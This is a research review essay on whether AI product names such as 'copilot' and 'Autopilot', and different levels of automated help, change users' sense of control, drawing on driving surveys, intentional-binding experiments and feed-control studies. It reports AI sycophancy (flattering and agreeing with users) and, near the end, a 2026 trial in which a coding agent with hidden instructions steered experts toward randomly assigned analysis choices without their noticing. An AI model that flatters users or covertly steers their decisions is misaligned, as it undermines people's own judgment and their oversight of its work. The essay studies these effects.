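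Assistants most resemble a human copilot in their ability to work alone. In 2021, Copilot completed code, and by late 2026 Autopilot could run a project. But a captain can also fly without the copilot, while many people direct an AI to do things they can't do themselves, such as writing a complicated spreadsheet formula. Sellen and Horvitz assume that the pilot understands the task more comprehensively than the copilot does. A user may understand what a spreadsheet is for better than the assistant does, but not how its formulas work.

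The duty to speak up is harder for AI models to match because they can be sycophantic, meaning that they flatter users and agree with them too readily. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real dilemma involving another person with a sycophantic AI. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three labels of increasing severity. The two stronger labels slightly lowered people's trust in the AI and their opinion of its objectivity, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They had little effect on how far its advice swayed people, so warning labels seem to be a poor substitute for a copilot that objects.

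### When a copilot becomes an autopilot

An assistant can stop being a copilot if its user stops paying attention, even when the software hasn't changed. Sarkar, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*, consider this a greater risk than factual errors, which they think developers know how to reduce. Most office work has no single right answer. A summary may contain no errors and still leave out the point that matters to its reader. People also tend to *satisfice*, or settle for something good enough instead of looking for the best. If AI output has no obvious mistakes, they will probably accept it. As more work becomes safe to delegate, they will practise critical thinking less.

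Sarkar and colleagues cite studies in which people who were unwilling to think hard relied more on technology, people who used AI produced more similar work, and a model that generated opinionated text shifted its users' opinions. These findings don't quite prove that users stop thinking. For example, people might produce similar work because they all recognised the same good suggestion. Still, Sarkar and colleagues identify a way of losing control that better models would make worse. Users who rightly expect a draft to be free of errors have less reason to read it closely, even if they can still edit or reject it.

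To counter this, Sarkar and colleagues built a spreadsheet assistant that helps people make shortlists. It suggests criteria, sorts the rows by them, and adds "provocations", short criticisms that point out risks, weaknesses and alternatives. This is closer to the copilot who speaks up, although the provocations criticize the AI's own criteria more than the user's ideas. The paper presents a prototype and a research agenda, but does not show that provocations make people think harder. Users might learn to skip them, as they skip other notices.

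Several of the paper's authors worked at Microsoft Research, and less than two years later Microsoft chose "Autopilot" as a product name. Sarkar and colleagues use the word for people who no longer exercise the control they have, while Microsoft uses it for an agent that people deliberately give control to. Neither use is much like the autopilot in an aircraft, which follows a course the pilots have set. Microsoft's Autopilot receives a goal and works out much of the course itself.

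Making Science Public argues that the word "copilot" is useful to companies because it is ambiguous. It can suggest a capable partner that does real intellectual work to investors, and a subordinate that leaves people in control to users and regulators. The essay quotes the columnist John Naughton, who complains that the human is "nominally in charge" while the metaphor makes dependency and loss of skill seem natural. It also says that companies selling agents had not really drawn attention to the change from assisting to acting. That was only partly true when the essay appeared, because Microsoft had announced its Autopilots shortly before, in June.

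Other critics also object to "assistant". For *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 examples of AI features from 53 apps and websites, and listed the assistant among the ways of presenting AI that hide its technical weaknesses. They chose examples from software they and their acquaintances used, and did not ask users what the word meant to them. To find out how a description affects people's expectations, researchers have to vary the description while keeping the system the same.

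### The same chatbot under different descriptions

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, did this with a travel chatbot. Participants had to choose a holiday in New York, Berlin or Paris and book a hotel and flights. The chatbot was really one of five hired customer-support workers, who followed a common script and did not know which description a participant had seen. Before the chat, the researchers told most participants that the bot was "modeled after" one of four characters:

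- a trained professional travel assistant (competent and warm);
- a shrewd travel executive (competent and cold);
- a toddler (incompetent and warm);
- an inexperienced teenager (incompetent and cold).

A fifth group saw no description. The first study had 140 participants, after the researchers removed 13 who suspected they were talking to a person. In a separate study, 80 other people each read one of the four descriptions and, without using the bot, said how likely they were to try it. All ratings in the table are on a 1-to-5 scale.

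| Rating | Incompetent characters | Competent characters |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to try it (separate study) | 1.50 | 2.95 |
| Expected usability before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

People were drawn to a bot presented as competent, but those who had used the one presented as incompetent liked theirs more. Khadpe and colleagues explain this by contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations. They conclude that users are less forgiving when a supposedly competent system makes mistakes. Their figures seem to support a milder conclusion, because the bot exceeded expectations in both groups. The people who expected a professional raised their usability rating from 3.10 to 3.58, so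 on average they were pleasantly surprised, but less so than the others.

By contrast, people wrote more to the warm characters (101 words on average, against 82) and were more willing to cooperate with them (4.23 against 3.85). Before the chat, they expected the warm characters to be friendlier, but by the end they rated both kinds about equally warm. Warmth made no significant difference to whether they wanted to keep using the bot.

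In another study, with 120 participants, Khadpe and colleagues compared five descriptions of an agent, ranging from toddler to trained professional. Only the toddler description stood out, with people's willingness to keep using the agent averaging 4.42, compared with 3.35 for the professional. The other four descriptions did not differ significantly from one another. The effect may therefore depend on very low expectations, or on people finding the idea of a toddler booking flights charming, so the study is weak evidence that ordinary differences between job titles matter.

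Nobody in these studies rated the word "copilot". Copilots are qualified pilots, so the word presumably implies competence. If so, it should persuade people to try a product and make them slightly harder to please afterwards. But these findings come from chats of 15 to 20 minutes with a bot that performed at a human level, and people reported what they intended to do. The researchers did not measure felt control or how carefully people checked the bot's work. They compared the kinds of words people used in the chats and found no significant differences between the groups.

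One description may not suit everything an assistant does. Desai, Chin and colleagues note in *Toward Metaphor-Fluid Conversation Design for Voice User Interfaces* (2026) that people describe the same voice assistant as a butler when they give it commands, a librarian when they ask it for information, and a companion when they chat. They asked 130 people which metaphors suited which situations, then had 91 people evaluate a voice assistant that changed character with the situation and one that always acted as an assistant. Participants found the changing one more enjoyable and likeable, and were more inclined to adopt it. A voice assistant takes on a character through its way of speaking, so this result reflects more than the effect of a label. A system that changes character may make it harder for users to remember who is supposed to be in charge.

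### What drivers think a name permits

Better evidence about supervision comes from research on cars. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, analysed a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Each driver heard the names of two driving systems, chosen at random from five, and said which activities would be safe while each system was on. All five systems steer and control speed at the same time but still need the driver's attention. Drivers were most likely to call each activity safe when the name was "Autopilot", Tesla's name for its system. Responses to the other four names differed less.

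Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests* reports that 48% of drivers thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with 33% for "ProPilot Assist" and 21% for "Traffic Jam Assist". Yet Tesla's manual described its steering function as a "hands-on feature", as the institute's president pointed out in Insurance Journal (2019). Digital Trends reports that 6% thought they could doze off with Autopilot on. It also notes that Cadillac's Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel in the right conditions, although its name sounds less capable.

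Tesla replied that the survey did not represent its owners or people who had used Autopilot. That limits what the survey can show about how Tesla owners drive, but it does not explain why the names produced different answers, since the name each driver heard was chosen at random. A more serious problem is that "Autopilot" was already famous in 2018, so some drivers may have been thinking of news stories about Teslas rather than of the word. The survey also recorded only beliefs, and people who say it is safe to let go of the wheel may not do it.

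With those reservations, the survey shows that a name can change how much supervision people think a system needs. Tesla's name suggested that the car needed less supervision than it did. The risk with Microsoft's Autopilot is somewhat different, because the agent is meant to work unattended much of the time. The name describes that fairly accurately, but it doesn't help users recognise when they should check on the agent.

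### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have given people the same assistant under the names "copilot", "assistant", "agent" and "tool" and compared what they did. The closest evidence about the word itself comes from *Language matters*, a 2024 survey by the analyst firm Valoir. Nearly 50% of workers said they would be most likely to use AI if it were a "virtual assistant", choosing that over several alternatives, including "copilot". The survey also found that 45% worried about AI acting on its own without human intervention. It measured which label people preferred, which may not affect how well they supervise an assistant.

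Making Science Public describes a 2025 experiment in which Petersen and Almore varied whether sentences presented an AI as an agent that does things. When the sentences did, readers held the company that made the AI less responsible for the AI's mistakes. This is relevant to slogans in which a copilot "unlocks productivity", but the experiment tested the grammar of descriptions, not product names.

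Claims about the effect of "copilot" are therefore still conjectures. The word could plausibly remind users that they are in charge, so that they check a draft more carefully, or it could lull them into checking less because they think a qualified colleague has already looked at it. The other studies don't settle this, because in all of them the label changed people's opinions, but none showed that it changed how closely they supervised a system.

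Testing the effect of the name would not be difficult. Researchers could give people the same agent under randomly assigned names, plant some errors in its work, count how many each group caught, and ask how much in control they felt. The experiment would have to run for weeks, because a name probably matters most before people have much experience with the product.

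## Does automated help weaken the feeling of control?

The survey of drivers recorded what people believed they were allowed to do, based on a system's name, which may differ from how much in control they feel while the system is running. Psychologists have studied that feeling in the laboratory, mostly with simple tasks lasting a few seconds. In several experiments, people felt less in control as a computer did more of the work. In others, help made people feel more in control even though it reduced their actual control.

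### Measuring the feeling with a clock

The simplest way to find out whether people feel in control is to ask them, but as Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) point out in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate them differently, even if they felt equally in control in each. Intentional binding is less open to this bias because participants report only times.

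The original method uses a Libet clock, an on-screen clock face whose hand goes round once every 2.56 seconds. A participant presses a button whenever she likes, and a beep follows a quarter of a second later. She then reports where the hand was pointing when she pressed the button or when she heard the beep. People make errors in reading the clock that have nothing to do with agency, so experimenters also record two baselines, one with only the press and one with only the beep. Comparing her reports with these baselines shows how much later the press seems when it causes a beep (action binding) and how much earlier the beep seems when a press causes it (outcome binding). Total binding is the sum of the two.

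Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012) brought this method to HCI in *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*. They compared pressing a button with tapping one's own forearm, where a contact microphone detected the tap. Among the 18 people they analysed, the button press seemed 7 milliseconds (ms) later than in the baseline and the beep 36 ms earlier, so the actual 250 ms interval seemed to last about 207 ms. With the arm tap, the shifts were 30 ms and 80 ms, and the interval seemed to last about 141 ms. Coyle (2013) took this to mean that people feel more in control when they use their skin as the input device, in *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research*. This may be because the tapped arm supplies extra sensations that confirm the action.

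In *Sense of Agency and User Experience*, Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues (2022) replicated the result with 21 people, finding a total binding of 54 ms for the button and 96 ms for the skin. They also tested a laptop's touchpad, which people tap as they tap their arm, and found only 41 ms. The difference therefore seems to come from using the skin, not from tapping instead of pressing.

The clock method is slow, however. Each of Coyle's participants needed 320 trials and about 70 minutes. People also can't watch a clock while they aim at something else on the screen. In a second method, *interval estimation*, participants estimate how many milliseconds passed between the action and its outcome. The experimenter subtracts the real interval, and a negative result means the interval seemed shorter than it was. This is quicker, but it can't show whether the action or the outcome seemed to shift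 in time. Coyle and colleagues consider it less robust, and better for comparing conditions than for measuring the amount of binding in any one of them.

### Help with a mouse

Coyle and colleagues used interval estimation in a second experiment, in which 24 people moved a mouse pointer from the centre of the screen to whichever of two targets they chose and clicked on it. The click caused a beep after a varying delay. The computer helped by pulling the pointer towards the nearer target, as if by gravity. At the highest level of help, the pointer went on to the target even if the person stopped moving the mouse.

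| Help from the computer | Average error in estimating the interval |
|---|---|
| None | −16.8 ms |
| Mild | −16.3 ms |
| Medium | +9.9 ms |
| High | +4.5 ms |

Mild help made almost no difference to binding, the measure of felt control, while medium help reduced it significantly and high help reduced it no further. The researchers had expected a gradual decline. Participants' comments suggested that they had noticed even the mild help, so knowing about help was apparently not enough to weaken the feeling of control. Mistakes are also unlikely to explain the drop at the medium level, because the computer had little chance of picking the wrong target.

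Coyle and colleagues suggest that there may be a "tipping point" beyond which a computer's help makes people feel less in control, but their evidence for it is weak. The overall difference between the four levels of help only just reached significance (p = 0.05), and individual errors varied far more than the averages did. With only four levels, the experiment also couldn't distinguish a sudden drop between mild and medium help from a steep but gradual decline.

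### A flight simulator

In the same year, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) published *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, an experiment with an autopilot. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, with no particular expertise in flying, watched a simulated aircraft follow its route. Avoiding another aircraft in its path required choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to engage it. The computer always detected the conflict, and it took over the remaining steps one at a time.

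| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Computer | Person | Person |
| 3 | Computer | Computer | Person |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds later to show whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the delay. After each block of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

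Felt control fell on both measures with each increase in automation. People judged the delay to be longer and rated their control lower. Within individuals, estimated delay and rated control had an average correlation of −0.84. At the first three levels, people pressed the same button and timed the same interval, and only the work before the press differed. Choosing the heading oneself therefore seems to make its result feel closer in time, even though the choice is over before the interval begins.

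The experiment has weaknesses besides its size. Participants pressed nothing at level 4 and had to time the delay from a green light and a sound, which makes that level hard to compare with the others. Automation also had no significant effect on the estimates when the delay was only 0.75 seconds. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a window of time that varies between tasks. That might be right, since Limerick and colleagues report that binding in simple button-pressing tasks breaks down beyond about 0.65 seconds. However, Berberian and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

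The drop in ratings is unsurprising, because people had done less and knew it. In this experiment, people's sense of control matched their actual control fairly well.

### A joystick with hidden help

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) found something quite different in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably and changed in width. The computer helped by reducing the distance between the cursor and the centre by a fixed percentage. If a person's own movement would have left the cursor 100 pixels away, it appeared 67 pixels away with 33% automation and 10 pixels away with 90%. With full automation, the cursor stayed on the centre whatever the person did.

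After each trial, participants rated their control and their performance from 1 to 7. With 33% automation, they felt more in control than they did without help. At 66%, 80%, 85% and 90%, their ratings of control did not differ significantly from those without help. They rated their control lower at 95%, and lower still with full automation, although they thought they were performing better than ever. They also felt less in control when the computer hindered them by increasing the error by 66%.

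Ueda and colleagues conclude that automation boosts the sense of agency until the level of automation exceeds 90%. Their figures support the more modest claim that a little help increased felt control and a lot of help did not detectably reduce it. People whose errors the computer had cut by nine-tenths felt about as much in control as people who had done all the tracking themselves. Felt control was therefore a poor guide to actual control here, at least until the computer was doing nearly everything.

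To explain this, Ueda and colleagues use the *comparator model*, in which people predict the result of a movement and feel that they caused the actual result if it matches. People can't easily tell a small correction to the cursor from their own good aim. At 95%, however, the cursor follows the target so closely that it no longer matches what their hands are doing. Ueda and colleagues add that people also treat success as a sign of control, and may rely on it more when they are unsure exactly what their movements should have produced.

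### Why the results conflict

The two experiments automated different things. In the flight simulator, the computer took over the decision first. Ueda's participants had no such decision to make, because they were all told to follow the centre of the bar, and the computer only made their movements more accurate. Someone who steers badly but sees the cursor land near the target still gets the result she intended, whereas someone who confirms a heading that the computer chose had no intention of flying that way until the computer suggested it. If this is the right explanation, an email assistant that tidies the wording of a reply should weaken the feeling of control less than one that decides whether to accept the meeting.

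The two experiments also differed in whether participants knew about the help. Berberian's participants could see the computer choosing headings. Ueda and colleagues did not tell participants about the automation, and they hid the cursor for the first five seconds of each trial so that its unnatural first movements would not reveal the help. But secrecy is probably not the whole explanation, because Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment by Inoue and colleagues in which help increased felt control even when people had been told about it.

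Reaching a goal may make up for losing control over the movements that lead to it. Limerick and colleagues describe a pointing experiment in which Kumar and Srinivasan varied how much control people had over a joystick. When people missed the target, binding weakened as the computer took over more of the movement, but there was no such pattern when they hit it.

Other experiments complicate this account. In the mouse experiment by Coyle and colleagues, people also chose the target themselves and got help only with the movement, yet binding weakened. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), 24 people steered a robot arm with a joystick and set the level of help with a dial. Higher levels reduced their sense of agency, even though they knew about the help and had chosen how much to get.

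| Study | What the computer took over | Measure | Effect of more help on felt control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coyle and colleagues | Part of a mouse movement | Binding | None at first, then a drop |
| Berberian and colleagues | Choosing, setting and engaging a heading | Binding and ratings | A drop at every step |
| Ueda and colleagues | Part of a tracking movement | Ratings | A rise at 33%, a drop beyond 90% |

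None of these experiments varied both what the computer took over and whether people knew about it. Separating their effects would take one experiment that tests all four combinations, ideally measuring both ratings and binding.

### Telling a computer what to do

In all of these experiments, the computer helped with a task while the person did or watched it. Users of AI agents more often give an instruction and wait for the result. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two online experiments on a very simple version of this.

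The analysis of the first experiment included 35 people. When they pressed a key, they heard a beep. A synthetic voice then spoke a direction, such as "left", and a square on the screen moved that way. In half of the trials, participants chose the direction by pressing an arrow key, and the voice repeated it. In the other half, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose a direction at random. They estimated the interval between the key press and the beep, the beep and the voice, or the voice and the movement.

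The key press and the beep seemed closer together than they were, which is the usual binding effect. Estimates of the time between the beep and the voice showed no significant shift. The voice and the movement seemed further apart than they were. Choosing the direction made no difference to any of these estimates.

Didion and colleagues doubted this design because the computer was responding to the beep and participants had no reason to care where the square went. For the second experiment, with 47 people in the analysis, they removed the beep and turned the task into a game in which a ghost won or lost 10 points depending on whether it moved left or right. Binding now appeared between the key press and the computer's voice (average shift −42 ms). The shift between the voice and the ghost's movement was +31 ms (p = 0.059), so there was again no binding for the final outcome. Choosing the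 direction still made no difference.

Didion and colleagues also asked participants directly to rate, from 0 to 4, how much they had caused the ghost to move. Participants mostly gave high ratings when they had chosen its direction and low ratings when they had only pressed the space bar, even if the ghost won points. Their judgement of agency thus depended on whether their command was specific, but the timing measure showed no sign that their feeling of agency did.

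The evidence about the judgement is stronger than the evidence about the feeling. Before testing for binding, Didion and colleagues used a regression to remove the effect of each interval's real length, then tested whether the remaining errors differed from zero. These errors normally average about zero across all trials, so if one interval has a negative average, another is likely to have a positive one. The analysis therefore shows that people compressed the first interval more than the last, but it is weaker evidence that the last had no binding at all. Didion and colleagues do report a similar pattern in the raw errors.

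The last interval also ran from the computer's voice to the ghost's movement, and the participant did neither. Participants did not estimate the time from their own key press to the movement, which might have been a better test of whether they felt they had moved the ghost.

A third limitation is that the experiment can't show whether people still judge that they caused an outcome when they gave a specific command and it turned out badly. When participants could choose the direction, they went for the points in more than 99% of trials, and Didion and colleagues left out the few exceptions. A company and its customer are most likely to disagree about who was responsible when the customer's specific command led to a bad outcome.

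The computer in these experiments was a scripted voice, not an AI agent. It repeated a one-word command and obeyed it within about a second. An agent that books a trip has to make many choices that its user never specified, so most of its work may be closer to the space bar than the arrow keys. Didion and colleagues accept that they cannot show their results apply to personal agents.

The researchers recommend adding some friction to systems so that people stop to think about their responsibility for what the computer does. They did not test this, and their participants took credit for specific commands without such prompting. Letting people give more specific commands might work just as well. But the more a user has to specify, the less work the agent saves, so this would be a poor remedy for people who delegated the task because they were too busy to think about it.

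### Commanding people

People may lose some of the feeling of control whenever they delegate, whether to a computer or to another person. Didion's first experiment was modelled on one by Pfister and colleagues (2014), in which a leader pressed a button and a follower then had to press another as quickly as possible. Both presses caused an outcome. Leaders showed binding for the follower's action, but neither leaders nor followers showed it for the final outcome.

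*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes a study by Caspar and colleagues (2018) in which commanders had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered someone to act than when they acted themselves. The people who received the orders also had a weaker sense of agency than when they chose freely. An order can therefore leave neither person feeling fully responsible for its result. When the order goes to a software agent, only the user's sense of responsibility can prompt a check of the result.

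Whether the partner is a person may still matter. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which people shared a task with a hidden partner, and either could cause a tone. Participants showed binding with a human partner whether or not they had caused the tone, but showed none with a computer partner, even when they knew they had caused it. This seems to conflict with Didion's second experiment, in which people showed binding for the computer's reply. The results may differ because Didion's computer answered a command, whereas Obhi and Hall's acted alongside the participant.

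How people give commands may also affect their sense of control. Bergström's and Didion's papers both cite a 2015 experiment by Limerick, Moore and Coyle, which found a weaker sense of agency with speech interfaces. If this also holds for conversations with today's assistants, people who talk to an agent may feel less in control than people who operate it by hand, even if it does the same thing.

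### Does binding measure agency?

A study of unreliable assistants makes binding harder to interpret. In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) analysed data from 34 people who had to avoid a drifting cloud of dots by pressing a left or right arrow key. Participants chose the direction in half the trials, and the computer chose it in the other half. A sound followed each key press, and participants estimated the delay. They worked with three assistants. On average, one was less accurate than the participants, one was about as accurate, and one was more accurate. In half the trials, the assistant also displayed a confidence level for each direction.

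When the assistant displayed its confidence, binding was strongest with the least reliable assistant. People judged the interval to be 184 ms shorter than it was, compared with 121 ms for the most reliable assistant. Without the display, reliability made no significant difference, but binding was stronger when the computer chose (156 ms) than when people chose for themselves (121 ms).

Vantrepotte and colleagues interpret binding as partly a sign of effort. If it measured only felt control, the results would imply that designers could make users feel more in control by building an inaccurate assistant that displays its doubts. They had predicted that people would put more effort into a task when they could not rely on the assistant, and that a display of confidence would help them see when more effort was needed. Effort could also explain the flight simulator results, since people had more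 to do at the lower levels of automation. It is less clear why binding should be stronger when the computer makes the choice. Vantrepotte and colleagues did not ask people how much control they felt, so there is no way to check whether stronger binding went with a stronger feeling of control.

A more basic objection is that binding may come from seeing one event as the cause of another. The original evidence for a link with intention comes largely from Patrick Haggard and colleagues. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* recounts their finding that the interval seemed longer, not shorter, when magnetic stimulation of the brain triggered the movement. But a voluntary button press also causes the beep that follows it, so researchers have to separate intention from causation before they can attribute binding to either.

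Buehner and Humphreys argued in 2009 that binding depends on causation, and Suzuki and colleagues made the same argument in 2019. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites recent studies in which binding was about as strong without an intended action as with one, and argues that any effect of intention is small. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* likewise concludes that binding occurs whenever cause and effect are linked.

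*A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* offers an explanation of how this could work. People perceive the times of events imprecisely and have expectations about how soon an effect follows its cause. When they think one event caused another, their estimate of the interval between them shifts towards what they expect. Depending on how late they perceive the action, this can make the interval seem shorter or longer. The model can therefore reproduce Haggard's magnetic stimulation result without giving intention any role.

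There is some evidence that acting oneself still shortens perceived delays more than watching someone else act. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* reports an experiment in which children and adults judged delays after they had acted, after the experimenter had acted, and between two unrelated events. Delays seemed shorter after either person's action than between unrelated events, so seeing a cause was enough to produce binding. They seemed shortest after the participant's own action, and the odds of a higher estimate were 26% greater when the experimenter had acted than when the participant had.

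This reply defends the link between binding and agency, but it also shows that binding does not measure agency alone. If binding differs between two designs, users of one might have felt more in control, or they might only have seen a clearer connection between a click and its result. Causation alone does not easily explain the flight simulator results, though, because the same button press had the same effect at the first three levels.

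Some studies, including Berberian and colleagues', found that intentional binding agrees with ratings of control, but others, including Dewey and Knoblich's, found no correlation. Berberian's finding is stronger because both measures support it, although the study had few participants. Coyle's tipping point is based only on binding and Ueda's only on ratings, so it would be a mistake to treat them as two estimates of the same threshold.

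### Does feeling in control make software better to use?

Designers have usually assumed that software is better to use when people feel in control of it. To test this, Bergström and colleagues had 42 people play a simple shooting game with the button, the touchpad and the skin sensor, for three minutes each. Since tapping the skin produces the most binding, it should have given players the strongest feeling of control and perhaps the best experience overall.

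The skin sensor scored higher than the touchpad on all three questions about control. The button scored higher than the skin sensor on one of the questions and about the same on the other two. Players also found the button more practical and easier to use, but the skin sensor more stylish and creative. They hit 96% of their targets with the button and 92% with each of the others. Bergström and colleagues think this better performance hid the effect of the stronger binding. However, they relied on average binding from their earlier experiment and did not measure it in these 42 people, so they could not check whether the players with the most binding also felt the most in control.

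How readily people accept an assistant doesn't depend only on binding either. Pagliari and colleagues propose that explaining a system's decisions strengthens users' sense of agency, which makes the system more acceptable. But in the 2023 study, by two of the same researchers, people rated the most reliable assistant as the most useful even though it produced the least binding. They seem to have cared more about whether it was right.

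Success may also affect how much control people say they have. Ueda's participants felt more in control when hidden help improved their tracking, and in Bergström's game, players who hit more targets tended to give slightly higher ratings on one of the control questions. An agent that made fewer mistakes might therefore get higher ratings for control without giving users more say in what it does. To find out whether users actually have more control, researchers would also need to test what happens when a user wants something the agent would not have chosen.

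## Can people feel in control while the system decides?

Giving people a control that does nothing is a simple way to separate felt control from actual control. Some "close door" buttons in lifts and some buttons at pedestrian crossings work this way. Researchers have studied such controls in software, along with controls that work but change very little. In 2026, researchers tested experts who could overrule an AI agent at any time but mostly didn't.

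### Sliders that do nothing

In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a social media feed with a slider that was supposed to select posts by popularity. The slider worked for some participants and shuffled the posts at random for others. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had a setting, whether or not it worked. If the posts were not what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

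Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, put the gain from the random slider in that study at about one point on a seven-point scale. They suspected that the gain was partly real, because the original feed showed ten posts at a time and moving the slider brought up new ones, so even a random slider gave people more to read.

In their own experiment, they randomly assigned 762 American adults to browse an endless feed of Twitter posts for 60 seconds with no setting, a working slider, a random slider, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. The largest difference in average satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. One reason is that most people ignored the settings. Only 64 of the 226 people with the random slider used it. Using it raised the estimated probability of feeling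 in control from 8% to 12%, but the data were also compatible with no effect.

Hsu and colleagues then analysed 123 people who browsed their own Twitter feeds. Those who had a slider but didn't use it felt more in control than those without one, though they were no more satisfied. The researchers suggest that people who used the slider and people who left it alone understood the question about control differently. Those who left it alone may have meant that they could change the feed, while those who used it may have meant that they had succeeded in changing it.

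Experiments on choice have also had mixed results. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, by Klusowski and colleagues, reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, in which choosing between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome. But Sloof and von Siemens (2017) found that people would pay for the right to make a completely uninformed decision, and paid more if they thought that deciding for themselves improved their chances. Illusions of control therefore exist, but designers can't count on creating one by adding a control that has no effect.

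### A little control over a forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied a control that worked. In their first experiment, 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students to estimate how the students had ranked on a maths test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. Most could choose between their own estimates and those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

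When people could not change the model's estimates, only 32% chose to use it. The share rose to 73% when they could overrule ten of the 20 estimates, and to 76% when they could adjust every estimate by up to ten percentiles. People with these options also forecast more accurately, because more of them used the model.

Those who could adjust each estimate moved it by only 4.7 percentiles on average. People in the group that could not make adjustments forecast without seeing the model's estimates, and ended up 18.7 percentiles away from them. The model therefore largely determined the forecasts even when people could correct it. In a later experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment did not affect whether people chose the model. In another, people who could adjust its estimates were more satisfied with the process and kept more confidence in the model after it made mistakes.

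These participants knew what control they had, because before choosing they had to type out a sentence stating exactly what they could change. They also had a practical reason to want some say, since they might spot a student the model had misjudged. The experiment shows that people value a small amount of real control, which is different from being satisfied with fake control.

### An agent with assigned opinions

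AI agents raise a harder problem, because users can have complete authority over a result and still let the agent determine it. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, which Anthropic published as *Who's Aligned to Whom?* in October 2026.

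The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has had. Each played the lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advice service for farms. The board wanted to extend the service to all farms only if it raised productivity by about 3–4%. Participants analysed the data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then submitted an estimate and a recommendation. They had to make five decisions, each with two defensible options.

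| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per dollar of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare levels, adjusting for differences between farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Farms to assess | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | Count each farm equally | Give more weight to farms that produce more |
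| Recommendation | Extend the service | End it |

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to give way if the data clearly favoured the other one. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that no participant suspected this.

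On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An option's share of the choices was thus 72 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. So on at least 72% of these decisions, the participant would have chosen differently if the coin had landed the other way.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect that was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the four earlier leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. The likely explanation is that the choice of measure and method affects the estimate, which determines whether the service seems to meet the board's threshold. An agent can therefore influence a recommendation through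 these choices without arguing for it.

### Persuaded or going along?

Participants might have followed the agent because it convinced them. Its arguments were honest, both options were reasonable, and people often adopt a colleague's view for these reasons. They might also have followed it because a plan already existed and questioning it would have taken effort.

The trial contains signs of both persuasion and going along. On 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks more like going along. But when participants had already taken a side and the agent then disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Someone who gives up a stated view has probably been persuaded, though they may also have assumed that the agent knew better.

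A further experiment could help separate these explanations by having the agent state a preference with poor reasons or none. If people followed the agent's preference just as often, its arguments were probably not what persuaded them.

Even people who were persuaded had usually heard only one side, because the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. A participant convinced by its case for yield per hectare might have been equally convinced by a case for yield per dollar, in which case the coin still decided the result. Whether people were persuaded or went along affects how one might help them, but it makes less difference to who or what determined the result.

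The order of events probably mattered too. On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. KIberblick compares this with *anchoring*, the tendency for the first number or proposal in a discussion to influence what follows. Professional experience doesn't necessarily prevent it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced both groups about equally, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it.

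The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reports in *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026) that the agent's influence in the Anthropic trial was not reliably lower among participants with more research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI. The trial had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from experience.

### Over-reliance without a right answer

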